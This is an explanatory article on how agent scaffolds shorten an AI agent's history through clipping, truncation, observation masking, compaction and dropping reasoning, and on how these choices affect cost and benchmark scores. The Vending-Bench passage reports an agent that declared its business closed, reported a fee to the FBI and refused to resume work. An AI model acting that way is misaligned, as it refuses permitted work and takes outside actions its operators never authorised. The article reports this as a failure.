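# How Truncating and Summarizing an AI Agent's History Affects Its Performance and Its Benchmark Scores

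## What do agent scaffolds remove from the model's view, and why?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing again. Agents repair software, search the web and run scientific simulations. The program around the model is called the scaffold, or in many sources the harness. It runs the loop and builds the text that the model receives at every step, so it determines how much of the agent's past the model can still see. That choice affects how well the agent works and how it scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare systems.

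### The agent loop

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process in one call. The model keeps no record of a task between calls, so the scaffold must supply the instructions, the task and the record of earlier steps with every call.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) traces the process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks the agent to fix a type error in a file. The scaffold sends the model this request along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a command that prints the file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the file's contents to the record and calls the model again. The model can now see the faulty line and returns a correction. On the next call, it returns a command to run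 the tests, whose output may be very long.

Each pass through the loop is a turn. It consists of the model's reasoning, its action and the observation (the text or image the tool returns). The sequence of turns in one attempt is the trajectory. If the scaffold removes nothing, the model works with its full history.

### The rules

Output clipping shortens a single observation before the model first sees it. A typical version keeps the beginning and end of a long output and drops the middle. This limits how much one output can add to the history. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that in early versions of the agent it describes, one long test run could add 30,000 tokens.

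With rolling truncation, the scaffold deletes the oldest messages once the whole history exceeds a fixed size, but it usually keeps the instructions and the task.

Observation masking is more selective. It replaces old observations with a placeholder and keeps all of the model's reasoning and actions. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, give the exact rule. They write turn *i* as a triple of reasoning, action and observation, T_i = (r_i, a_i, o_i). When the scaffold prepares the prompt for turn *t*, it substitutes o'_i for each earlier observation:

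```
o'_i = p_i    if i < t − M
o'_i = o_i    if i ≥ t − M
```

The placeholder p_i is a short text such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity", and *M* is the number of recent turns whose observations stay readable. The rule masks observations because they made up around 84 percent of an average turn in preliminary runs by Lindenbauer and colleagues. The prompt still grows without limit under masking, but more slowly, because the reasoning and actions keep accumulating.

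Compaction replaces older history with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. In the same notation:

```
s_t ~ π'( · | o_si, s_last, T_(t_last+1), …, T_(t−1−M) )

next prompt = ( o_sys, o_user, s_t, T_(t−M), …, T_(t−1) )
```

Here π' is the summarizing model, o_si is its instruction, s_last is the previous summary, and t_last is the last turn that summary covered. The summarizer reads s_last and the turns after t_last, except for the latest *M*, and writes a new summary s_t. The agent continues with its system instructions o_sys, the task o_user, the new summary and the last *M* turns in full. The scaffold repeats this whenever *N* + *M* turns have accumulated since the last summary; Lindenbauer and colleagues set *N* to 21 and *M* to 10. This keeps the number of full turns in the prompt within a fixed range. It also means that every summary after the first is partly a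 summary of a summary, so once a summary omits a detail, later summaries can't recover it from the earlier turns.

The last rule concerns private reasoning, the text that many recent models write for themselves before they act. A scaffold or model provider can leave this text out of later prompts, so the model sees what it did earlier but not the thinking behind it. The opposite policy, keeping the text, is called retained reasoning. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) calculates the cost of agent runs on the assumption that reasoning never carries forward to the next call. By contrast, an October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* required developers to return the unmodified reasoning block that accompanied a tool request, together with the tool's result.

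Tirmazi and colleagues sort such rules into selection, which keeps a subset of the original material, and generation, which may write new text. Clipping, truncation and masking are mostly selection, while summarizing is generation. Most of the trouble arises because both kinds of rule remove material before anyone knows what the model will need next.

### One run under every rule

Suppose an agent starts from a prompt of 2,000 tokens and works for 60 turns, each with 300 tokens of reasoning and action and an observation of 1,500 tokens. (These observations are large, since Kumar and Pandey found medians below 300 tokens in published coding runs.) The table gives the size of the prompt for turn 61. Clipping caps each observation at 500 tokens. In the last row, 200 of the 300 tokens of reasoning and action are private reasoning.

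| Rule | Tokens in the prompt | What the model can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 110,000 | Nothing is missing |
| Output clipping at 500 tokens | 50,000 | Two thirds of every observation, including the newest |
| Rolling truncation to 32,000 tokens | 30,800 | All of turns 1 to 44 |
| Observation masking, *M* = 10 | about 35,000 | The observations of turns 1 to 50 |
| Compaction, 1,000-token summary, *M* = 10 | about 21,000 | Turns 1 to 50, except what the summary repeats |
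| Discarding private reasoning | 98,000 | The reasons behind 60 actions |

The masking figure includes the prompt, 60 × 300 tokens of reasoning and action, ten observations, and a little for the placeholders. Truncation leaves 16 turns because a seventeenth would exceed the limit. The compaction figure applies just after the scaffold writes a summary. With *N* = 21, the prompt then grows again to about 57,000 tokens before the next summary.

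The methods remove very different kinds of content, which token counts don't show. Suppose the agent ran the tests in turn 20, and the output named a missing configuration file. Under masking, the model at turn 61 can still see that it ran the tests, and any remark it made about the result, but it can't reread the output. Rolling truncation removes the whole episode, so the agent may well repeat it. A summary might preserve "tests failed because of a missing file" but omit the path. Clipping could have removed the file's name at turn 20 itself, if the name was in the middle of the output. If the scaffold discarded only private reasoning, the test output would remain, but the model would lose any conclusion it had drawn from the output and never written in an action or a visible message.

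### The original reasons

The hardest constraint was the context window. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, accepted 8,192 tokens in its standard version and 32,768 in a larger one. The run above would have overflowed the smaller window after four turns and the larger one after eighteen, so some kind of removal was unavoidable. Windows in 2026 are far bigger. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, 256,000 for Kimi K2.6 and 1.05 million for GPT 5.6 Sol. All 60 turns fit easily into any of these, and GPT 5.6 Sol could hold more than 500 such turns, but very long runs still reach the limit.

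The second reason is cost. Each call includes the whole history, so the provider processes an early observation dozens of times. Over the 60 calls in the example, the prompts add up to about 3.3 million tokens, although the final history has only 110,000. At $10 per million input tokens, the price that Tirmazi and colleagues give for Claude Fable 5, the input alone would cost about $33. Doubling the number of turns would roughly quadruple that cost.

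Prefix caching changes this calculation a great deal. When a prompt begins exactly as the previous one did, the provider can reuse the computation it has already done for the shared beginning and bill those tokens at a lower rate, typically a tenth of the list price according to Kumar and Pandey. In words, their formula for a single turn is:

```
cost = cached price × reused tokens
     + full price × new tokens
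     + output price × generated tokens
```

An agent that only appends to its history can reuse nearly all of its input from the cache. In the example, about 97 percent of the input would come from the cache, reducing the cost from $33 to about $4. Kumar and Pandey simulated the cache for 600 published coding runs and got 98.6 percent. Cost estimates that ignored caching were about seven times too high on average.

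The discount applies only up to the first token that differs from the previous prompt, which matters for every rule in the table. A masking window that moves each turn changes the history about ten turns from the end, so the provider has to reprocess those ten turns every time. In the example, the masked prompt of 35,000 tokens for turn 61 would cost as much as 19,700 tokens at full price, while the unmasked prompt of 110,000 tokens would cost as much as 12,350. Under these assumptions, the masked prompt stays more expensive until the run has passed about 110 turns.

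Scaffold designers can remedy this by removing material in batches. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, found that SWE-agent, a research scaffold from Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, has a setting that moves the mask's boundary only every few turns. If the boundary moved every tenth turn, the masked prompts in the example would cost an average of about 7,400 full-price tokens per call, clearly less than the full history. Actual bills also depend on cache misses and the provider's prices. Lindenbauer and colleagues measured savings of more than half from masking in four of their five model configurations.

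Compaction breaks the cache once per summary, and the shorter prompt can then grow without breaking it again until the next summary. Generating the summary also costs money, because the summarizer must process a sequence of turns that it cannot read from the cache. In experiments by Lindenbauer and colleagues, summaries accounted for up to 7.2 percent of the cost of a run.

Even with caching, a long history raises costs for whoever operates the model, because generating each new token takes computation that grows with the length of the text before it. Belcak and colleagues measured three open-weight models on rented hardware and found that generating a token cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Retail prices often don't reflect this difference, because providers tend to quote one price per million tokens regardless of input length.

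The third reason is quality, because models do not use all parts of a long input equally well. Tirmazi and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' finding that accuracy drops when the relevant passage is in the middle of a long text, and they use "context rot" to mean the general decline in a model's reasoning as its input grows. On this view, a model's effective context window is much smaller than its official one. Zhang and Yakobson (2026) had the same concern with *MatClaw*, an agent for materials science, and limit models with an advertised window of a million tokens to 200,000, citing the published studies and their own retrieval tests. This reason depends on the particular model more than the other two do, because capping the input of a model that handles long inputs well removes information without improving quality.

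### Permanent and recoverable removal

Removing material from the prompt does less damage if the agent can fetch it again. When the history in MatClaw exceeds its cap, the scaffold keeps the newest messages intact, cuts somewhat older tool outputs to their beginning and end, replaces still older ones with placeholders, and drops the oldest messages. The complete record stays on disk. The model writes a short summary at every step, so it can later scan the summaries to find the step it needs and load the full text. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* similarly moves long outputs to a scratch file, and the notice left in the prompt has instructions for searching that file with the tools available to the agent.

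deepset's *SlidingWindowCompactor*, a component in the Haystack framework, performs rolling truncation. According to its documentation, the removed messages "cannot be recovered or summarized".

Storing the full history does not by itself let the model recover what was removed. Codex and similar agents keep the full transcript, but after a summary the model works from the summary. *Inside the Scaffold* reports that OpenHands, another open-source coding agent, never deletes its raw record of events. People can use that record to replay a session afterwards, but the model receives the condensed view. A scaffold could write a fresh summary from the stored transcript before every call, but developers avoid this because it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues show that for an 800,000-token coding session on Claude Fable 5, a single 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26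 minutes to generate.

An agent can also sometimes recover lost information from the environment. If it has lost the contents of a file, it can read the file again, which uses a turn, provided it remembers that the file matters. It cannot recover the output of a test on code it has since changed, or its own earlier reasoning, in this way.

### What scaffolds do by default

Current defaults vary widely. *Inside the Scaffold* found that mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold for benchmark runs, removes nothing, so the run crashes when the history exceeds the context window. OpenCode first replaces tool outputs older than the most recent 40,000 tokens with markers, and summarizes only afterwards. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, kept the most recent 40 messages by default in its August 2026 documentation, or about 20 turns if each turn produces one message from the model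 and one from a tool.

Providers now offer to remove context on their own servers. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional form of observation masking, whose version is dated 19 September 2025. By default, it starts once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool results. In the 60-turn example, it would act after turn 55 and clear 52 observations, shrinking the prompt from 101,000 tokens to about 23,000. Developers can also set a minimum amount to clear, so that the rule doesn't invalidate the cache to remove only a few tokens. A companion setting clears private reasoning, by default from every turn except the latest. Anthropic counts a whole series of tool calls as one turn, so an agent working alone on a single request would lose none of its reasoning.

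Summaries tend to come later. Anthropic's *Compaction* gave a default threshold of 150,000 tokens in May 2026, after which the server drops every message before the summary. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), set its threshold at 90 percent of the context window in February 2026. OpenAI has a service comparable to Anthropic's, but it returns an encrypted item instead of a readable summary. The item carries forward earlier state and reasoning, but developers cannot inspect what it has kept.

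Inspect's default scales with the model's context window, so it would compact at 180,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window and at 900,000 in a million-token window. A limit of 40 messages or three tool results stays fixed until a developer changes it. On Claude Fable 5, which has a million-token window, Anthropic's default would begin to clear observations when the window was only a tenth full.

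## When does removing history help an agent?

Deleting history usually makes a run cheaper, and in several experiments it also made agents more successful. But long histories cause mistakes in different ways, and a deletion rule that prevents one kind of mistake can cause another.

### Overlooked facts

A model can fail to use a fact that is in its prompt. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a study of how agents break down on long tasks, gives the example of a shopping agent that filters for new products only, visits many pages and then puts a "Renewed" item in the cart, even though the restriction is still in its prompt. In another example, a user tells an agent never to touch a database's payments schema. Much later, during a cleanup, the agent proposes dropping an index on the payments tables.

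*ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated survival world, found a similar pattern with documentation. Agents read the relevant pages early and missed the finer details later. Most eventually recovered when the environment reported an explicit error, but they did worse when no error prompted them to act.

Removing unrelated tool output may help in these cases, as long as the rule keeps the instruction. Observation masking would keep it, but rolling truncation could delete it if the user gave it mid-run.

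### Outdated observations

An observation describes the world at the moment of the tool call, so it can become outdated. Suppose a coding agent prints a file in turn 10, changes it in turn 12 and prints it again in turn 14. The history now has two versions of the file, and only their order shows which is current. If the model copies a line from the older version into its next edit, the edit won't match the file. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave outdated file contents as one reason for masking old observations.

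### Repeated errors

In training, a language model learns to predict the most likely next token, so a history full of mistakes can make further mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The prompt pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives a word and adds its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong.

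Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which the paper attributes to length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors in the history rose. Larger models were no less susceptible to these errors, but the errors did not affect models that reason before they answer.

Even a small loss of accuracy matters over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete without error with probability *s* is roughly:

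```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

The chance of a flawless run falls below one half after 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step, and after 35 steps at 98 percent.

Real agents correct themselves, but their failures still cluster. In SWE-agent runs with GPT-4 Turbo, Yang and colleagues found that an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5 percent chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 57.2 percent chance after one failed edit. Imitation of earlier errors may contribute to this drop, but difficult edits are also more likely to fail the first time.

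An agent can also repeat earlier actions that made sense when it first took them. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent playing Pokémon with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepts over a million tokens. Once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google called this observation anecdotal.

Some failures can be worth keeping in the history. *When to Forget* (2026) points out that a record of a rejected candidate stops the agent from trying it again, but is no longer useful for this once the agent has finished the subgoal. *When to Intervene* (2026) examined runs in which an agent made several errors. Agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type but only 47.5 percent of later errors of a different type. Part of that gap may be because some types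 of error are easier to fix than others.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. At 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value, they stopped it, edited its history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then checked the next two or three entries that still needed a correct value. Adding a note that identified the error and gave the right value raised the share of correct entries to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for a note without information. When they instead rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value, the share fell from 50 percent to 44 percent, even though the correct value was now in the prompt. The environment still held the wrong value, and the cleaned history gave the model no reason to go back and correct it. Most continuations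 used up their 24-step limit, which may explain part of the difference.

In a second experiment, which used simulated phone and computer apps, agents saw a message reporting that a database change had either succeeded or failed. When the change had not taken effect, reporting success instead of failure lowered task success from 45 percent to 28 percent. When the change had taken effect, reporting success raised it from 38 percent to 49 percent. Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote errors rather than simply deleting them, so their results apply most directly to scaffolds that summarize or repair a history.

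### Early measurements

Yang and colleagues published an early comparison of full and shortened histories in 2024. They ran GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug fixes from real Python projects. SWE-agent normally masks all but the last five observations and shows files 100 lines at a time. They varied these settings separately.

| Setting | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Last five observations, 100-line viewer (standard) | 18.0% |
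| Full history | 15.0% |
| 30-line viewer | 14.3% |
| Viewer showing the whole file | 12.7% |

With masking, the agent solved nine more tasks, a gain of three percentage points. Showing it the whole file hurt performance more than keeping the full history did, and showing only 30 lines hurt almost as much as showing the whole file.

Some of the gain from masking may come from giving the agent more turns, rather than from the model making better use of a shorter prompt. Each run had a budget of $4, and when that ran out, the scaffold submitted whatever edits the agent had made. About 31 percent of the runs with GPT-4 Turbo used up the budget. Keeping the full history makes each turn cost more, so the agent gets fewer turns for the same money.

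Yang and colleagues had chosen the standard settings with a smaller test on 37 other tasks, averaging five samples per setting. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher with masking than with full history in all four pairs of settings, by 1.0 to 2.1 points. Claude 3 Opus scored higher with masking in three pairs, by 0.1 to 2.7 points, and 1.3 points lower in the fourth. One task out of 37 is worth 2.7 points, so masking never changed a score by more than the equivalent of one task. Doubling the viewer to 200 lines lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score every time, by up to 4.9 points.

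*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested rolling truncation over much longer runs. Its agents managed a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, ordering goods by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The model saw the last 30,000 tokens of its history and could save notes in three kinds of database. With GPT-4o mini, the researchers also tried limits of 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents that kept more history performed worse. They ran each version only five times, though, and results varied widely. At 30,000 tokens, only two of GPT-4o mini's five runs ended with a profit.

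Backlund and Petersson doubted that long inputs alone caused the agents' breakdowns. All the models they tested could accept at least 100,000 tokens, far more than the limit on the history. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its history reached that limit and stopped growing. If growing input were the cause, sales should have collapsed while the history was still growing.

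Across nine models, they also found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped. That figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its memory was full. Without it, the correlation is about 0.81. The higher correlation doesn't prove that length caused sales to stop either, because both dates depend on how much an agent does on each simulated day. The timing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decline is better evidence than the correlation.

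Breakdowns typically began when the agent misread its situation. It assumed goods had arrived because the expected delivery date had come, tried to stock the machine too early and got an error. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet then declared the business closed, reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime and refused to resume work. A smaller memory limit would eventually delete the original misreading, but not the agent's later messages repeating it.

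### An expense-entry task

*Less Context, Better Agents*, by Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), reported larger gains with a newer model, GPT-5. The agent entered hotel bills into Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software. One bill, for $333.05, listed a room rate, two hotel taxes, entertainment and room service. The agent had to create a line for each item, choose its category from a list of 23 and enter the amount. It succeeded only if the amounts added up exactly to the bill's total. The 50 bills had between 4 and 23 lines, with a median of eight.

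Every tool response described the form's full current state, using 500 to 3,000 tokens. GPT-5 tended to stop and ask questions, so a second model, GPT-4.1, played the user and answered them. Without this simulated user, GPT-5 completed only 8.0 percent of the bills. The researchers kept the simulated user while comparing three ways of handling the history.

The pruning rule kept the five most recent tool calls and their responses. It deleted older pairs, including the agent's actions, so it removed more than observation masking would. The instructions and the contents of the bill stayed in the prompt. Each line takes two or three calls, so five calls covered about two lines. Another version added a short model-written summary of the three most recently deleted messages.

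| Rule | Bills completed | Tokens | Time for 50 bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 71.0% | 1,481,000 | 14.56 hours |
| Last five tool calls | 79.0% | 535,000 | 5.39 hours |
| Last five tool calls and a summary | 91.6% | 553,000 | 5.79 hours |

These are averages over five runs. Lodha and colleagues describe the token counts as totals for all 50 bills, but they look more like averages for a single bill. If the reported output of about 2,500 tokens covered all 50 bills, each would get only 50 tokens, which is too few to enter a bill. Either way, the ratios between the rules are the same, and pruning cut token use by almost two thirds.

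The benefit of pruning alone is less certain than the benefit of adding a summary. The 95 percent confidence intervals for full history (65.1 to 76.3 percent) and pruning alone (73.5 to 83.6 percent) overlap slightly, while the interval for pruning with a summary (87.5 to 94.4 percent) overlaps neither. All three intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if repeated attempts at the same 50 bills were independent.

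The result did not depend on keeping exactly five calls. Keeping three gave 74.0 percent and keeping ten gave 80.0 percent, both better than full history. The three rules also ranked in the same order for other expenses. Completion rose from 76.0 to 86.6 to 95.0 percent on car rentals and flights, and from 75.6 to 89.4 to 96.1 percent on business meals and gifts.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not need the simulated user, completed 88.0 percent of the hotel bills with full history, 92.0 percent with pruning and 94.5 percent with pruning and a summary. Pruning reduced its token use by 39 percent but increased the time for the 50 bills from 6.20 hours to 10.70, whereas GPT-5 took less time with pruning.

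Lodha and colleagues say pruning helped because it removed outdated form states. In one of their examples, the agent reads the form when it contains a single room charge of $180. It adds other lines, reads the form again and makes several more calls. Then it relies on the first reading and enters the room charge a second time.

To test the explanation, they sorted every failed attempt by cause. With full history, 34 of 73 failures occurred because the agent used an outdated state. Pruning reduced these to 6 of 53, but failures from stopping too early doubled from 9 to 18. In their example, pruning had removed the remaining balance of $240 from the prompt, and the agent submitted the form with $195 still unallocated. Adding the summary reduced total failures to 21, of which 3 were from stopping too early and 4 from using an outdated state.

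The pattern fits the explanation well, but it is indirect evidence because the researchers classified failures after the runs instead of adding outdated forms to some histories and not others.

### From forms to other tasks

Form-filling is an unusually good case for deleting history. Each new response describes the whole form, so it replaces the earlier ones. The bill, which lists everything the agent has to enter, stays in the prompt. If the agent loses track of the balance, it can read the form again. Even so, pruning without a summary doubled the number of early stops.

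Many tasks lack these properties. A web page that a research agent read in turn 5 is usually still accurate in turn 50, and later pages may not repeat its information. Debugging falls in between. An edit makes an old printout of a file misleading, but a test that ruled out one cause of a bug remains useful for the rest of the run. Lodha and colleagues limit their claim to structured, form-driven tasks with long tool responses and a strict criterion for completion, although they expect the principle to extend to similar business software.

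Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Agent*, tested the opposite situation, in which the final task draws on the whole conversation. They wrote 405 conversations of roughly 10 to 25 exchanges about everyday planning and coding, in which the user changes the subject, returns to earlier topics and revises instructions. GPT-4.1 met 86.0 percent of the requirements with the full history, but only 55.2 percent with just the last four exchanges. Three other models also lost about a third of their scores.

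Hu and colleagues then selected history by topic. Their system sorts the exchanges into branches, gives the model the current branch in full and summarizes the others. GPT-4.1 reached 88.9 percent this way, slightly more than with full history, while the average prompt in a 20-exchange conversation shrank from about 9,500 tokens to 4,100. The team designed both the method and the benchmark, so the small gain needs independent confirmation. The loss from keeping only recent exchanges is much larger than this gain, although a very similar rule helped with hotel bills.

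### How much weakness remains in 2026

Newer models find information in long inputs much more reliably. In a multi-needle test, researchers hide several similar passages, the needles, in a long text and ask the model for a particular one. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for a version with eight needles.

| Input length in tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
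| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing problem with long inputs, but he noted that the company had reported the benchmarks itself.

Broader tests from earlier in the year found larger weaknesses, though they predate Astra. *ATLAS* (2026) measured 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most models' scores declined steadily up to 128,000 tokens and then diverged. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12.0 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, and GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 points at 128,000 to 5.8 at a million. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the models that did not drop so suddenly.

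Length is only part of what makes long inputs difficult for models. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic inputs at 128,000 tokens and made the tasks harder in other ways. It tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several did well on the easier tasks, but performance "uniformly crashes" as difficulty increases. Most tests limited output to 16,000 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

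Finding a planted passage is easier than using a long history because the question tells the model what to look for, the passage contains the whole answer, and nothing later in the text makes it false. In the payments example, the agent has to realize unprompted, during an unrelated cleanup, that an old rule about the payments schema applies. In the hotel example, it has to recognize that a later reading has replaced an earlier one. Google drew a similar distinction in its Pokémon report between retrieving facts from a long context and using that context for multi-step reasoning.

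A scaffold can turn some of this work back into retrieval. OpenAI describes an experimental Codex feature that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills and search earlier windows for requirements or test results. Astra's scores on needle tests suggest it would be good at finding such details, but it still has to search when it needs them.

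## What is lost when a long tool output is clipped?

Masking, rolling truncation and compaction mostly remove material that the model has already read. Clipping removes part of a tool output before the model reads it, so the model can't have noted anything from the missing text. Franke (2026) points out in *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* that filtering an output this early may leave out unexpected evidence, whereas an agent that archives an output after reading it can still restore the original.

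### Ways to shorten an output

The simplest rule keeps only the beginning, or head, of the output. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (Xiao, Gao et al., 2025) reports that Trae Agent, a coding agent, keeps the first 16 kilobytes of each output. This works well for a search that lists the best matches first, but it can cut off the result of a test run, which usually comes at the end.

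Other scaffolds keep the beginning and end of a long output. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* recommends limiting each output to 10,000 tokens, half from the beginning and half from the end, with a marker between them stating how many tokens were removed. OpenAI recommends this format because the model is used to it. A developer who raises the limit gives the model more information, but in a form that may be less familiar to it. The guide includes no measurements of this trade-off.

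A limit can be set in lines, characters, bytes or tokens. A line limit barely restricts a minified code file, which packs all its text into a few very long lines, so some tools limit both lines and bytes. The limits also vary widely in size. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined the code of seven agent frameworks. langchain-core kept the first 500 characters of a tool output, while smolagents deleted the middle of any output longer than 20,000 characters. Three frameworks didn't cut outputs at all, so nothing limited a long output until the context window filled up.

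A file viewer shows one window of a file at a time, such as 100 lines in SWE-agent. The agent can scroll to read the rest, but it has to decide to do so.

Finally, a second model can read the whole output and condense it. Xiao and colleagues show a 1,995-token test log that mostly listed passing tests. GPT-5 mini cut it to 259 tokens by replacing the list with a short remark that the tests mostly passed and keeping the one failing test. Keeping only the end of this log would have worked too, because the failure came after the list. Condensing has a clearer advantage when the important line could be anywhere in the output.

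Some scaffolds clip different types of output differently. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* keeps command outputs of up to 100 characters and replaces longer ones with a line count. It cuts error messages to 200 characters and labels them by error type, and it saves outputs of more than 8,000 characters to a file. An error label and 200 characters may be enough to identify a missing file, but they would rarely include the chain of function calls that led to a crash.

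### A test log with the error in the middle

Suppose an agent changes how a program loads its settings and then runs all the tests. The log has 30,000 tokens, or about 120,000 characters in 2,000 lines. The first 999 lines list tests that passed. At line 1,000, the step that prepares the test database fails because the settings file has no `timeout` value. Every later test that needs the database fails with the message "database unavailable", and the last line shows 310 failures.

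With a limit of 10,000 tokens, a head-and-tail clip keeps roughly the first and last 333 lines. The model sees passing tests, then a long series of database failures and the total. The clip removes line 1,000, and the remaining text points to the wrong cause.

If the scaffold joins the two remaining pieces of the log without marking the cut, the log looks complete. The agent may restart the database or rewrite the connection code, then run the tests again. Each new run produces a log of about the same length, so clipping removes the same part. The agent could repeat this for many turns without making an obvious mistake, since each action is reasonable given the text it has.

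A bare marker, such as "20,000 tokens truncated", shows that part of the log is missing, but the agent still has to work out what to do about it. It might print the middle of the log, run a single test, or rely on the failures it can already see.

A notice with advice removes most of that uncertainty. If it includes the location of the saved log and advice to search it, the agent can look for the first error and find line 1,000 in one turn, using perhaps a few hundred tokens. If the scaffold has not saved the log, the agent can run the tests again and stop at the first failure. That works here because the error occurs every time. An intermittent failure might not happen again, and then the clipped text was the only record of it.

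*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* tested output defects by restoring them one at a time while keeping the model, tools and task the same. The agent had to identify the culprit in recordings of another agent's system activity. When a defect that clipped output was restored, the agent lost a median of 27 results per run, or the results of 40 percent of its calls. Damaged results did not always lead to a wrong answer. In one test, the agent named the culprit in all 15 runs, contrary to the study's prediction.

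### How often clipping happens

Logs of this size are rare in published coding runs. Kumar and Pandey based their cost estimates on 600 runs from a public collection, 150 for each combination of two scaffolds (OpenHands and SWE-agent) and two open-weight models (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and Minimax-M2.5). The median observation had 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the combination. Nine out of ten observations had fewer than about 1,260 tokens, and the largest had 33,494.

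Kumar and Pandey attribute the short length of the typical observation to the design of the tools, which return part of a file or the result of one test instead of everything a command could print. Clipping does not explain it, because SWE-agent allows 100,000 characters by default, or roughly 25,000 tokens, which is far above the median. They also found that edits accounted for 30 percent of turns but 52 percent of all observation tokens, because the editor prints the changed code back to the agent. Shortening observations further would therefore often remove code that the agent was working on.

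The scaffolds left a truncation marker in only 518 of the 56,164 observations (0.92 percent), but 367 of the 600 runs (61 percent) had at least one. An average run had about 94 observations, which gave even a rare event many chances to occur. If the markers had fallen on runs at random, about 58 percent of runs would have had at least one. The actual share is close to that, so clipping was not confined to a few unusual runs.

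Tools that return business or project data can exceed their limits far more often. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examines software that connects coding agents to code hosts, project trackers and similar services. In the software's logs, 28 percent of requests for the changes in a proposed code revision returned more than 8,000 tokens, as did 37 percent of requests for a project tracker's largest work items.

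### What agents do about the missing text

Kumar and Pandey classified the agent's next action after each truncation marker. In 468 cases, the scaffold had added advice to the marker, such as narrowing the query with a search command. The agent narrowed its query in 76.9 percent of these cases and ended the run in one. After the 50 markers without advice, it narrowed its query 44.0 percent of the time. No agent repeated the same command.

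The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only 50 bare cases. If the cases are independent, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 31 to 58 percent. That whole range is well below 76.9 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the notices were not randomly assigned. Bare markers may have come from different tools or followed different kinds of output, and in some of those cases the agent may not have needed the missing text.

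Kumar and Pandey also didn't check whether the narrower query returned the right content. In the test-log example, a search for "database" would count as narrowing the query even if it returned only the later failures. The collection's creators had excluded runs that reached the turn limit, so the data would omit an agent that kept rereading a clipped log until it ran out of turns, which is the kind of run that clipping damages most. The results may also differ for the strongest proprietary models.

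Petrova and colleagues found that, in the logs of their own software, no agent ever asked for the next part of a response that exceeded its limit, although agents could do so. The result did not hold in two other sets of logs. It seems to show the opposite behaviour to what Kumar and Pandey found, but the findings are compatible, because an agent that runs a narrower search has not asked for the next part of the original response.

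If agents rarely ask for more output, the part they see first has to include what they need. Petrova and colleagues tested whether it also matters where in that part the information appears. They gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a bug report and a shortened list of files, and asked which file probably contained the relevant code. In the original order, the right file came first in half of the 100 tasks. Sorting by keywords raised this to at least 70 percent, but accuracy changed by no more than 2.8 points for any model and did not always improve.

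Petrova and colleagues conclude that the right file has to be somewhere in the visible part but doesn't have to be at the top. The claim that it has to be visible is an inference, since their test changed the order of the files and did not deliberately remove the right one. The right file can also be missing without any clipping, because their simulated file search failed to find it in 44 percent of the full set of 500 tasks.

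### When fetching it again cancels the saving

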